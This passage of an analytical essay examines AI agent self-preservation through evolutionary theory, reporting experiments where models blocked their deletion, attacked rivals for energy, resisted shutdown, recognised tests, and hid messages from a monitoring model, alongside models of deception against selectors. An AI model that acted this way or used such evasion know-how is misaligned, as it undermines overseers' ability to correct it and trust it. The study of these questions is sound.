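The overall rates don't show how much the models differed. Replacing deletion with restriction cut blocking by 39 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, but hardly changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's behaviour. Some of the scoring is debatable. Claude Haiku 5.5 often handed the decision back to the human, and Zhang and colleagues counted this as delay, though they accept that deferring can be reasonable. The simulated human never replied after handing over the decision, so the tests don't show how agents would respond to somebody who insisted.

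### Language models competing for energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language model agents in a simulated world, where they moved around a grid of 30 by 30 squares, collected energy and died when they ran out. Agents could also share energy, reproduce, or kill other agents and take their energy. The researchers explained these rules to the agents but didn't tell them to survive.

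In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with little energy and no source of more. OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 per cent, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. The published rates are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each model had only about six trials.

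In another test, the agents had to fetch treasure from the north of the grid. When the route was safe, all but one of the models obeyed in every trial. When it led through poison that would soon kill them, four of the eight models obeyed in only a third of trials. Masumori and Ikegami interpret this as survival overriding the task. But three models that always obeyed got only about half as far north as they did on the safe route, so the poison may have killed them before they reached the treasure. In that case, even an agent whose only goal was the treasure would have had no reason to enter the poison.

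The agents also reproduced without being told to, and in one run their numbers grew exponentially. There is little sign that this population was evolving, because every agent in that run used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers describe no inherited differences between agents. Very few agents died, which also left little for selection to act on.

Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to training. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people avoiding danger and competing for resources. Natural selection may have shaped those habits in our ancestors, and the models may have picked them up from text. If so, selection is part of the explanation, but it acted on humans long ago.

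### Are the models continuing a story?

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, argues that much of the apparent deception and blackmail by language models comes from their skill at continuing stories. A model in a romantic scenario will declare its love, and a model in a rogue-AI scenario will write what a rogue AI would. People have written many stories about machines that don't want to be switched off, so a model threatened with shutdown has many examples to imitate. An essayist replying to a reader in the Human Progress newsletter adds that the same models resist shutdown in one setup and comply in another, depending on the wording, which the essayist thinks looks more like role-play than a stable drive to stay alive.

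Some of the evidence fits this objection well. When Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence telling agents that they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 to 17 per cent. The sentence changed neither the rules nor the energy at stake, so an agent reasoning only from those should have attacked as often. But Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of the trials with or without the sentence.

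Models can also be sensitive to wording for the simpler reason that they are unsure what people want. Thorstad describes a test in which three leading models often resisted shutdown while working through a set of problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in the three models they tried.

SURVAIVAL gives mixed evidence about imitation. Blocking fell from 24 to 18 per cent when the researchers exaggerated the consequences into a disaster, though it should have risen if models were simply continuing a dramatic story. Stories about threatened machines also don't explain why agents protected an ordinary software tool from a cost cut at least as often as they protected themselves. But Qwen3.8-27B's reasoning kept returning to the goal it had been given, which Zhang and colleagues thought looked more like playing a role than protecting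 itself.

The team could read the reasoning of three models. For two of them, at least 95 per cent of runs included a statement that the model was probably in a test. Both still showed self-preservation, in 29 and 48 per cent of runs. This makes it less likely that they resisted because they believed the danger was real, but role-play or habit could still explain the behaviour.

Imitation and reasoning can also work together. A model may learn from human writing that people who want to finish something try to stay alive, and then apply that idea to its own task. Even an agent that is only imitating self-preservation can do damage if it has access to real tools.

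### Telling selection, reasoning and imitation apart

These experiments test how existing models behave, so they can't show that selection made the models protect themselves. Selection could have done so only if self-protection met Lewontin's three conditions. Boudry makes the same point about deception, which selection would produce only if it were heritable and helped agents outcompete honest ones over many generations.

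Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports on a simulation called Emergence World, whose makers say agents committed crimes because they had time to evolve distinct personalities. The word "evolve" can be misleading here, because an agent that changes during its own existence is developing or learning, which requires no selection.

An experiment could separate the three explanations by changing one thing at a time.

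| Change | If selection is responsible | If reasoning is responsible | If imitation is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose which agents to copy at random | Self-preservation does not spread | It still appears | It still appears |
| Make survival useless for the agent's goal | It persists at first | It disappears | It persists if the story still fits |
| Keep the consequences but remove any resemblance to familiar stories | It persists if agents still recognise the danger | It persists | It fades |

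The first row needs two sets of populations that start from the same model with small heritable differences. In one set, agents that survive longer make more copies. In the other, the experimenters make the same number of copies but choose the agents at random. After many generations, they put agents from both sets through new tests. If 45 per cent of agents in the first set protect themselves and 30 per cent in the second set do, selection accounts for the extra 15 percentage points. The experimenters would need several populations of each kind, because a trait can also become common by chance.

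Running the experiment with and without inherited memories would show whether selection had changed the agents' design or only the notes they pass on. If agents that start with empty memories still protect themselves more than agents copied at random, they must have inherited the difference through their design.

The other two rows are harder to test cleanly. Selection might favour agents that are better at working out why they should survive, and their self-preservation would then also disappear when survival stopped being useful. The influence of stories is hard to remove too, because so much human writing contains ideas about survival. Experimenters could describe the same situation in invented terms, without mentioning machines, death or shutdown, but a capable model might still recognise it.

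*The Odyssey of the Fittest* (Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2025) compared three kinds of agent in a text adventure: one produced by an evolutionary algorithm, one trained by a statistical learning method, and one based on GPT-4o. As danger increased, the agents made less ethical choices to survive. The design is useful for comparing agents with different origins, but the researchers had given all three a drive to preserve themselves, so the experiment couldn't show where such a drive comes from.

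## Competition and hidden information

Some of the dangers an agent faces come from rivals that need the same food, mates or hardware. Selection acts on those rivals too, so whether caution helps an agent depends on how cautious the others are. It also depends on what each side knows. Hidden information is information that one side has and the other lacks, a situation economists call information asymmetry.

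### The Hawk-Dove game

Animals of the same species often display and threaten when they compete, but seldom injure each other seriously. Biologists used to explain this restraint by its benefit to the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, used game theory and computer simulations to show that restraint can also benefit the individual.

The Hawk-Dove game is the simplest version of the argument. Two agents compete for a prize that adds V to fitness. A Hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury lowers its fitness by C. A Dove displays but runs away if its opponent attacks. Two Hawks are equally likely to win, and two Doves share the prize.

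| | Average gain against a Hawk | Average gain against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

If Hawks make up a share p of the population, a Hawk gains p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V on average, and a Dove gains (1 − p)V/2. The two are equal when

p = V/C

When the prize adds 2 to fitness and an injury subtracts 10, the population balances at one-fifth Hawks. If there are more Hawks, they injure each other so often that Doves do better. If there are fewer, they do better than Doves because they mostly meet Doves and take the whole prize. The London Review of Books' *Evolution and Theory of Games* explains that both types must do equally well at the balance point, because otherwise the more successful one would spread.

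Caution therefore persists whenever the loss from injury (C) exceeds the value of the prize (V). When V exceeds C, Hawks take over, even though everyone would do better in a population of Doves. For example, if V is 10 and C is 4, each member of an all-Hawk population gains 3 on average, compared with 5 in an all-Dove population.

Inherited learning can tip this balance because it changes how much a type loses when one of its members dies. In the earlier example of novices and experienced agents, an experienced agent was worth 1.55 new copies if its learning died with it, but only one if copies inherited everything. Suppose that losing a fight is fatal and that the prize, V, is room for 1.2 more lasting copies. If learning dies with the agent, the cost of losing, C, is 1.55, and Hawks make up about 77 per cent of the population. If copies inherit it, C falls to 1, which is less than V, and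 Doves disappear.

Meeting relatives has the opposite effect. Let each agent meet its own type in a share r of encounters and a random member of the population in the rest. The balance then moves to

p = V/C − r/(1 − r)

In the example where a fifth of agents were Hawks, Hawks disappear if r is one sixth or more. When agents meet their own type more often, Hawks suffer more harm from fighting each other and Doves share peacefully more often.

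Agents can also avoid fights by adjusting to their opponent. Maynard Smith and Price found that it was stable to display at first and fight seriously only if the opponent did. Maynard Smith's *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* (1989) describes contests in which both animals can see a difference between them, such as which one was there first. It is then stable for them to let that difference decide the winner without a fight.

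Suppose agents in the example fight if they arrived first and retreat if they arrived second. They gain 1 on average, while a lone Hawk among them would lose 1 and a lone Dove would gain only 0.5. But the convention depends on shared information. If each agent believes it arrived first, both will fight.

### When only the winner is copied

In the Hawk-Dove game, an agent that avoids a fight still gets something on average. In a winner-takes-all contest, only the winner gets anything, which can make it worthwhile to gamble with survival.

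Suppose ten agents compete for one place in the next generation, and the highest score wins. A cautious agent always scores 1. A gambler has a 50 per cent chance of destroying itself and otherwise scores 1.5. If agents left descendants in proportion to their scores, selection would favour caution, because a gambler scores only 0.75 on average. But when only the highest score counts, one gambler competing against nine cautious agents wins half the time, and each cautious agent wins less than 6 per cent of the time.

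Gambling therefore spreads. When everyone gambles, each agent still has about a 10 per cent chance of winning, as it did when everyone was cautious, but half the agents now destroy themselves. An agent that became cautious again would win only if all nine gamblers died, which happens once in 512 contests.

Most contests have more than one winner. A lone gambler among cautious agents gains if its chance of surviving the gamble is greater than the share of contestants that win. With one winner among ten agents, an 11 per cent chance of survival is enough, but with nine winners the chance must exceed 90 per cent.

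Gambling has no such advantage when the competitors are identical copies. If all ten agents share a design, that design gets the place whichever agent wins. If they all gamble, the design gains nothing and has a one in 1,024 chance of losing all ten.

### What a warning is worth

Some agents can detect a coming danger that their rivals can't. Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010), in *The fitness value of information*, calculated how much this kind of information can add to a type's long-run growth. Their examples concern wet and dry years, but the same calculations can apply to quiet and dangerous periods.

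Suppose quiet and dangerous periods are equally common and each affects the whole population. Agents must choose in advance whether to work or take cover. Those that work multiply by 7 in a quiet period, those that take cover multiply by 3.5 in a dangerous one, and those that choose wrongly die.

If all agents of one type make the same choice, the first mistake wipes them out. An uninformed type does best by splitting, with half its members working and half taking cover. It then multiplies by 3.5 in quiet periods and 1.75 in dangerous ones, which comes to about 2.47 per period in the long run. A type with a perfect warning multiplies by 7 and 3.5, which comes to about 4.95 per period, exactly double the uninformed type's growth factor.

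The best split between working and taking cover depends only on how often danger comes. If one period in a hundred is dangerous, 1 per cent of agents should take cover, however much the others gain by working. Desert plants similarly leave some of their seeds dormant each year, so a drought can't kill them all.

The doubling is an example of a general limit. In information theory, the amount by which a signal reduces uncertainty is measured in bits, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues proved that a signal carrying I bits about the environment can multiply growth by at most 2 to the power of I. The limit is lower for rare dangers because a warning system usually only confirms what agents would have guessed.

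A warning can also add less to growth than the limit allows. In a milder version of the example, workers multiply by 5 in quiet periods and by 1 in dangerous ones, while agents in cover multiply by 1 and 3 respectively. The table shows how much a perfect warning adds to growth in each version.

| Share of periods that are dangerous | If a wrong choice is fatal | In the milder version |
|---|---|---|
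| 50% | 100% | 56% |
| 10% | 38% | 12% |
| 1% | 5.8% | 1.1% |

These figures are also roughly the most growth a type can give up for a perfect warning without ending up worse off. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* makes the point that free information never lowers fitness, but gathering it uses resources, so organisms may do better without it. According to *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025), each further bit of information adds to fitness, but by less than the one before.

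An agent that can't get a warning shouldn't always play safe. In the milder version, an uninformed type does best with no members taking cover if fewer than two periods in seven are dangerous, and with all of them taking cover if more than six in seven are. Between those limits, only some members should take cover. Hidden dangers favour caution in every member only if the dangers are common or caution sacrifices little growth. If they are rare but deadly, selection favours a type in which a few members take cover.

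### Many sensors or one

The limit of 2 to the power of I assumes that every agent receives the same signal. Suppose the warning in the fatal version is right 80 per cent of the time. If all agents see the same warning and follow it, one false signal will kill them all. Their best split is for 80 per cent to follow it and 20 per cent to do the opposite, which gives a growth factor of about 3.00.

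Now suppose each agent has its own sensor, also right 80 per cent of the time, and the sensors err independently. If every agent follows its own signal, about 80 per cent will choose correctly in every period, and the growth factor rises to 3.96. Rivoire and Leibler (2010), in *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments*, describe how such a population can be better informed than any of its members.

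Kobayashi and Sughiyama (2019) proved in *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells* that a population whose members sense separately does, on average, at least as well as one whose members share a signal of the same accuracy. The advantage comes from selection, because agents that happen to receive a correct signal leave more descendants. A population with a shared signal can still do better for a while if the signal happens to be right. The proof assumes that the population can grow without limit, so the result may not hold when space is short.

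Identical copies can lose this advantage. If a thousand programs use the same model to judge whether a message is dangerous, they may all misjudge the same message, so their combined judgments provide little more information than one. Copies with different experience are less likely to make the same mistake, so a population can be less well informed as a whole when agents pass on everything they have learned.

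Inheritance can also partly make up for a missing warning. In the fatal version, every survivor of a dangerous period had taken cover, so a copy that inherits its parent's choice also inherits information about the last period. If conditions stay the same nine times in ten, this information raises growth by about 44 per cent when agents use it well. A perfect warning would then add only 38 per cent, instead of the 100 per cent it adds without inheritance. *Informations in models of evolutionary dynamics* (Rivoire, 2015) shows that inherited information gives no benefit if each period is independent of the last.

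### Signals that are hard to fake

An agent often knows more about itself than its selector does. The selector is whoever or whatever determines which agents get copied, such as a mate, a company or an automatic test. If the selector favours healthy agents, unhealthy ones gain by appearing healthy.

The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that animals solve this problem with handicaps. A peacock's long tail is hard to carry, so a peacock that survives with one must be in good condition. Many biologists doubted the idea until Alan Grafen gave it a mathematical basis in *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (1990). Grafen showed that honest signalling can be stable if a given display reduces a weak animal's fitness more than a strong one's.

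Suppose that being chosen gives an agent an average of 0.10 more lasting copies, and that a display lowers a healthy agent's chance of survival by 0.04 and a weak agent's by 0.12. If survival and new copies count equally, only healthy agents gain by displaying, so the selector can trust the display. If displaying lowered a weak agent's chance of survival by only 0.08, every agent would display. They would all be less likely to survive, and the selector could not use the display to tell which agents were healthy.

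Honesty requires that

cost to a healthy agent < benefit of being chosen < cost to a weak agent

The display needn't be wasteful for healthy agents, since the condition still holds if they lose nothing by displaying. But if the only convincing displays are dangerous, selection favours taking the risk. In the example, a healthy agent lowers its chance of survival by 0.04 because the selector can't inspect it directly.

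Relatives have less reason to deceive each other. A chick that exaggerates its hunger can get more food, but it may be taking that food from a sibling that shares many of its genes. Identical copies don't need to use resources to prove that their signals are honest if selection acts only on their shared design. In the earlier example of two copies on an overloaded machine, each could report its condition, and the one in worse shape could shut down.

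Inherited learning can make a signal of skill unreliable. Suppose a company chooses software agents by their record of finished work, which is evidence of skill because an unskilled agent couldn't have produced it. If copies inherit the record along with the parent's other files, a copy that runs on a weaker model will appear just as skilled. But if the company knows that two agents are exact copies, it can test one and learn about both.

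### Ofria's organisms that stopped replicating

Selection can also produce agents that behave differently when a selector tests them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports a case from computer scientist Charles Ofria's work.

Ofria was studying how self-copying programs, or digital organisms, evolve to withstand harmful mutations when mutations are frequent. Organisms could replicate faster by performing certain tasks, and Ofria wanted to remove this effect. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

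Replication rates stayed level at first but later rose. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to respond to those inputs by halting replication, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main environment.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because some organisms now performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. If a thousand mutants each did a task half the time, about 500 would not do it during the test and would get through. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and deleting, as the experiment ran, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

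The organisms did not need to understand that they were in a test. Mutants that happened to stop replicating in the test survived, and their descendants inherited the response. The organisms did not learn either, so a population can come to deceive its selector even if agents pass on only their design.

The story is one of 32 that Lehman and colleagues chose from 90 submissions because they were surprising. It shows that selection can produce such behaviour, but not how often it does. In another of the stories, a test failed without any concealment. Researchers wanted networks to learn which foods were poisonous, but presented food and poison in strict alternation. The networks evolved to alternate between eating and not eating, regardless of which was presented.

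### When deception spreads

Ofria's two attempts at a solution differed in how often they checked for the unwanted trait. Suppose that a hidden trait multiplies growth by 1 + g in each period, and that the selector finds and deletes a share d of its bearers each period. The trait spreads if (1 − d)(1 + g) > 1, which is the same as

d < g/(1 + g)

A trait that adds 20 per cent to growth spreads unless the selector catches more than one bearer in six every period. If the selector tests each new mutant only once, a lineage that passes keeps the 20 per cent advantage afterwards. A strict one-time test therefore only delays the trait, as long as new mutants keep appearing and some pass.

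Inherited learning can make concealment easier. If one agent learns to recognise a test and its copies inherit its notes, they can all use that knowledge immediately. Ofria's organisms needed many mutations and deletions before they could recognise a test. Some AI models can already do this, including two in the SURVAIVAL experiments, though those two didn't hide their self-preservation.

Copies can also use what they have in common to communicate without the selector noticing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which one language model hid messages for another in ordinary text, while an equally capable model looked for them. GPT-4, now an old model, hid its messages successfully 26 per cent of the time. Models succeeded much more often when they shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. Agents with the same inherited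 memories would share plenty of such knowledge.

But identical copies can also give each other away. Suppose that a selector has only a 1 per cent chance per period of catching any one deceptive agent. If it deletes every copy once it catches one, a group of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of losing all its members in the first period. Selection then favours deceptive agents that are hard to link to one another. (Harris's model of self-designing programs includes a theorem about the deception of human evaluators.)

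### Racing without knowing who is ahead

Rivals may also not know each other's strength, and in some contests this makes them safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The model can also apply to other races in which competitors gain speed by taking fewer precautions.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. It then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

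If no team knows any capability, including its own, each can only weigh averages. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The two effects balance when

s = μ/(en)

Teams take full precautions if this is 1 or more. Two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2 take full precautions, so there is no risk of disaster.

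If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut safety to keep up. In the same example, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/2. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the result depends on Δ, the gap between the two strongest teams. The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, just low enough to deter the runner-up from taking even greater risks to overtake. If their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2, the leader's safety level is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If the gap is 1 or more, the leader takes full precautions.

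The table gives the overall chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance of capabilities is always safest, but the third row shows that it can be safer for all capabilities to be public than for each team to know only its own. In these examples, what teams know matters less than how much safety slows a team down relative to differences in ability. When μ is close to zero, ability hardly counts, and the only equilibrium is for teams to take no precautions. The contest then resembles the one in which ten agents gambled for a single place.

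The model leaves out ways knowledge can help. Teams can't negotiate, inspect each other or merge, and they choose their safety level once. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that keeping capabilities secret can also make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

Copying affects both the gap, Δ, and the enmity, e. If one team obtains a copy of its rival's system, Δ may fall almost to zero. If both sides know this and the copies work for hostile owners, the model predicts that the leader will take almost no precautions. If the competitors are instead copies that care only about the success of their shared design, e is zero, and full precautions give all of them the best possible result.

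### When ignorance of strength leads to a fight

Hidden strength has the opposite effect when rivals could divide a prize by agreement. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and each loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins. B is equally likely to be strong, with a 70 per cent chance of winning a fight, or weak, with a 30 per cent chance. A strong B would gain 60 on average by fighting, so it will accept any offer of at least 60. A weak B would gain only 20, so it will accept any offer of at least 20.

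If A knows whether B is weak or strong, it offers the right amount and there is no fight. If A doesn't know, it can offer 60 and keep 40 for certain, or it can offer 20, keeping 80 if B is weak and expecting 20 from a fight if B is strong. B is equally likely to be weak or strong, so the low offer gives A an average of 50. A therefore makes the low offer, and half the time this leads to a fight that both could have avoided.

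Hammond and colleagues describe this trade-off between demanding more and risking refusal, and warn that more capable AI may not remove it. The difficulty comes from the agents' interests, since a weak B gains by passing for strong. A strong B therefore can't prove its strength just by announcing it.

Software agents may have better ways to prove such claims than animals do. Hammond and colleagues suggest that agents could let others read their code, or reveal private information only on condition that doing so won't make them worse off. Two copies of the same program already have much of the information such an inspection would reveal. They may still have little information about each other's hardware, recent notes or instructions, any of which could decide a fight.

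Revealing rivals' strength to each other reduces the danger if they can reach a binding agreement, but if they can only race, they may learn that the race is close and conclude that they should take more risks.

### Rivals that can study a copy

An agent that shares its design with many copies also has trouble keeping its weaknesses secret. A rival that gets hold of one copy can experiment on it without the other copies knowing.

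Suppose an attacker has 50 methods, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of working against a given design. The attacker has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. That method may work against all of a thousand identical copies, but the attacker may have to search again for each of a thousand different designs.

Hammond and colleagues expect many AI agents to run on a few similar models and so share security flaws. They describe an experiment with simulated networks of up to a million agents, in which one doctored image could make an agent ignore its safeguards and pass the image on. The number of rounds needed to reach every agent grew with the logarithm of the network's size, so a network a thousand times larger took only a few more rounds.

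Differences in what copies have learned protect them only if the flaw lies in what they have learned. Two agents with different notes may fall for different lies, but if the flaw is in their shared weights, both are vulnerable to the same attack. Inherited notes can help once a copy has survived an attack and recorded it, because other copies can then prepare. If the first attack reaches every copy at once, however, none may survive to record it.

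## How selection weighs rare disasters

An attack that works against every copy of a design may come only once in many generations. Until then, agents without a defence can copy themselves faster than agents that maintain one. Whether selection preserves the defence depends on how often such attacks come and whether they kill agents one at a time or all together.

### Independent deaths and shared disasters

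Suppose a safe type doubles each generation. A risky type takes fewer precautions, so its survivors multiply by 2.2, but each member has a 1 per cent chance per generation of dying before it copies itself. If the deaths are independent, a large population loses almost exactly 1 per cent of its members each generation. The risky type's growth factor is 2.2 × 0.99, or 2.178, so it outgrows the safe type indefinitely.

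Now suppose the 1 per cent chance applies to the whole type at once, so that every member dies about once in a hundred generations. The average growth factor is still 2.178. But growth factors multiply from one generation to the next, so after a single zero the type is extinct, however much it had grown before.

Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, illustrate the independent case with a mother that lays two eggs in a place where each nest has a 50 per cent chance of flooding. If she uses one nest, both eggs survive or neither does. Using two makes her less likely to lose both, but on average one egg survives either way. In a large population where nests flood independently, spreading the eggs has no long-run advantage, because the single nests that survive make up for those that flood. If a second nest takes even a little extra effort, selection favours using one.

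### Geometric mean fitness

Let W₁ be a type's growth factor in the first generation, W₂ in the second, and so on. A population that starts with N₀ members has, after t generations,

N = N₀ × W₁ × W₂ × … × Wₜ

The constant growth factor that would lead to the same number is the t-th root of the product of the W's. Over a long time, a condition with probability p occurs in about a share p of generations. If a type multiplies by a in good generations and by b in bad ones, and bad ones have probability p, the root therefore approaches

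G = a¹⁻ᵖ × bᵖ

Autzen and Okasha (2022) explain in *On geometric mean fitness* that in a large population with no limit on growth, the type with the highest geometric mean fitness (G) eventually dominates.

The ordinary average of the yearly growth factors can be above 1 even when G is below 1. Sober (2001) discusses an example from Lewontin and Dan Cohen, in which a population multiplies by 1.1 in nine years out of ten and by 0.3 in the tenth. The average is 1.02, so the expected size grows by 2 per cent a year. But G is about 0.966, so a typical population shrinks by more than 3 per cent a year. The expected size grows only because a few populations that happen to avoid bad years become enormous.

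The table shows both measures for the risky type when disasters occur in 1 per cent of generations and kill different shares of its members. The safe type's growth factor is 2.

| Share killed | Growth if the same deaths are independent | Growth if they come together (G) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.189 | 2.185 |
| 90% | 2.180 | 2.150 |
| 99.99% | 2.178 | 2.006 |
| 100% | 2.178 | 0 |

A type can lose all but one in ten thousand of its members every hundred generations and still outgrow the safe type, as long as it is numerous enough for some members to survive. If none survive, G is zero.

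Starrfelt and Kokko give an approximation that shows why shared fates matter:

G ≈ μ − ρσ²/(2μ)

Here μ is the average fitness of the type's members, σ² is the variance of an individual's fitness, and ρ is the correlation between the fitness of two members in the same generation. In a large population, ρ is close to zero when fates are independent, so the variance hardly matters, and ρ is 1 when all members share the same fate. The approximation works only for small fluctuations. For the risky type with a total disaster, it gives about 2.17 when the true value is zero, so it badly underestimates the danger of extinction.

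### Bet-hedging

A bet-hedging type has lower average fitness in exchange for less variation in fitness between generations. Starrfelt and Kokko use a standard example in which wet and dry years are equally common and plants cannot predict which is coming. The figures are the number of seeds each plant leaves, in hundreds.

| Type | Dry year | Wet year | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
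| Dry-year specialist | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.790 | 0.762 |
| Wet-year specialist | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.775 |
| Generalist | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Mixed (44% dry-year, 56% wet-year plants) | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 |

The generalist has the lowest average, but it displaces both specialists in the long run. Biologists call it a conservative bet-hedger because each individual takes little risk. The mixed type is a diversified bet-hedger, whose members each take as much risk as a specialist, or nearly as much, but don't all fail in the same year. In the approximation, the generalist lowers σ² and the mixed type mainly lowers ρ. Many real strategies do some of both.

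The dormant desert seeds mentioned earlier are diversified bets, and gut bacteria do something similar. According to *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals*, about one in a million cells in a fast-growing population of *E. coli* stops growing, which can let it survive an antibiotic that kills the rest. The surviving cell's descendants again produce dormant cells at the same low rate, so they inherit the tendency to produce a few dormant cells rather than dormancy itself.

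Selection may favour individual risk-taking when members' fates are less correlated, as it did in simulations in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* (Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen, 2019).

### When the careless take over first

The geometric mean rule implies that the risky type that can lose every member should never beat the safe one, because its G would be zero even if the chance of disaster were one in a trillion. But the rule describes the long run in an unlimited population, and a real population may not last that long.

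Suppose limited space keeps the population at 10,000, with 5,000 agents of each type at the start. The safe type doubles and the risky type multiplies by 2.2, so the ratio of risky to safe agents rises by a factor of 1.1 per generation. After t generations without a disaster, the number of safe agents is

10,000 / (1 + 1.1ᵗ)

Without a disaster, the number of safe agents falls below one after about 97 generations. If each generation has a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of none in that time is 0.99⁹⁷, or about 38 per cent. When that happens, no safe agents are left, and the next disaster wipes out the whole population.

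In the other 62 per cent, the disaster comes early enough to leave some safe agents alive without rivals. If it comes after 50 generations, about 84 of them remain, and they can fill the space again in seven generations. (The calculation treats their decline as smooth. Random births and deaths would usually eliminate the last few somewhat sooner, which makes the odds a little worse.)

Safe agents that survive one disaster can still be displaced later. Suppose a mutation produces a single risky agent whose descendants spread. They need about 194 generations to displace everyone else, and the chance of no disaster in that time is about 14 per cent. If such mutants keep appearing, the population lasts only if a disaster interrupts every takeover, because once a takeover is complete, the next disaster leaves no survivors.

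More generally, let N be the size of the population, a the ratio of the risky type's growth factor to the safe type's, and p the chance of disaster per generation. Starting from equal numbers, the risky type takes over in about

T = ln N / ln a

generations, and the chance that no disaster comes first is about e⁻ᵖᵀ. Selection protects against a danger only if it recurs before the careless have taken over, which means that 1/p, the average wait for a disaster, has to be well below T.

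| Population | Risky type's growth factor | Chance of disaster per generation | Generations to take over | Chance that no disaster comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.2 | 5% | 97 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 2.2 | 1% | 97 | 38% |
| 10,000 | 2.2 | 0.1% | 97 | 91% |
| 1 billion | 2.2 | 1% | 218 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 2.04 | 1% | 466 | 0.9% |

Selection protects less well against rarer disasters, even though each is just as deadly. Making the population 100,000 times larger helps, but it only slightly more than doubles the time careless agents need to take over. Selection does better in the last row, where dropping the precaution speeds up growth by only 2 per cent. The careless agents then spread so slowly that a disaster almost always strikes before they take over.

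### What the finite-population models add

Proulx and Day (2001), in *What can Invasion Analyses Tell us about Evolution under Stochasticity*, identified a flaw in the geometric mean rule: it assumes that a new type stays rare long enough to meet every kind of condition in its proper proportion. In a finite population, a new type may reach fixation (the point where every member belongs to that type) during a run of good years, before a bad year arrives. In their simulations, the probability of fixation predicted the course of evolution in small populations, while the geometric mean was the better predictor in large ones. Stearns (2000) similarly warned that the geometric mean may not predict which strategies we find if low fitness values will not occur for a long time.

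*The evolution of bet-hedging adaptations to rare scenarios* (2007) estimates how often a rare environment must occur for bet-hedging to evolve. In its simplified model, a type can switch between strategies at random. Let s be the advantage of switching in the rare environment and θ the rate at which that environment occurs. Selection favours switching by a ratio of at least R when, approximately,

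sN > log R and θN > √R

For a ratio of ten in a population of 10,000, the rare environment has to occur more often than about once in 3,200 generations. This condition is much more lenient than the one in the safe and risky example, probably because a type can prepare for a rare event by committing very few of its members, so types that don't prepare gain little and spread slowly.

Even where G correctly predicts which type wins, it doesn't measure how likely a population is to survive. In *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) simulated populations that started with 100 members and had a G of 0.95, so all of them were heading for extinction. Those with more variable growth were more likely to be alive after 100 generations than those that declined steadily, because a lucky run of good generations could keep them going.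 The amount of variability that gives a type the best chance of survival therefore depends on whether it is already heading for extinction and on how far ahead one looks.

*Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (2026) treats it as an open question which bet-hedging strategy selection favours in finite populations at real risk of extinction.

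### Bacteria that evolved to hedge

Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental evolution of bet hedging*, watched a bet-hedging strategy evolve from scratch. They grew 12 lines of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* for 16 rounds, alternating between still and shaken flasks of broth. In each round they waited for cells whose colonies had an inherited appearance different from that of the colony that started the round. They used one such colony to start the next round and discarded everything else, so a lineage that kept the same colony appearance was certain to die, however fast it grew.

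At first, each round produced another mutant with a new appearance. In the ninth round, two of the 12 lines produced bacteria that switched at random between forming opaque and translucent colonies. These lines already contained one kind when the experimenters excluded the other, and both lasted through the remaining seven rounds. None of the control lines, in which the experimenters selected for the original appearance, evolved switching.

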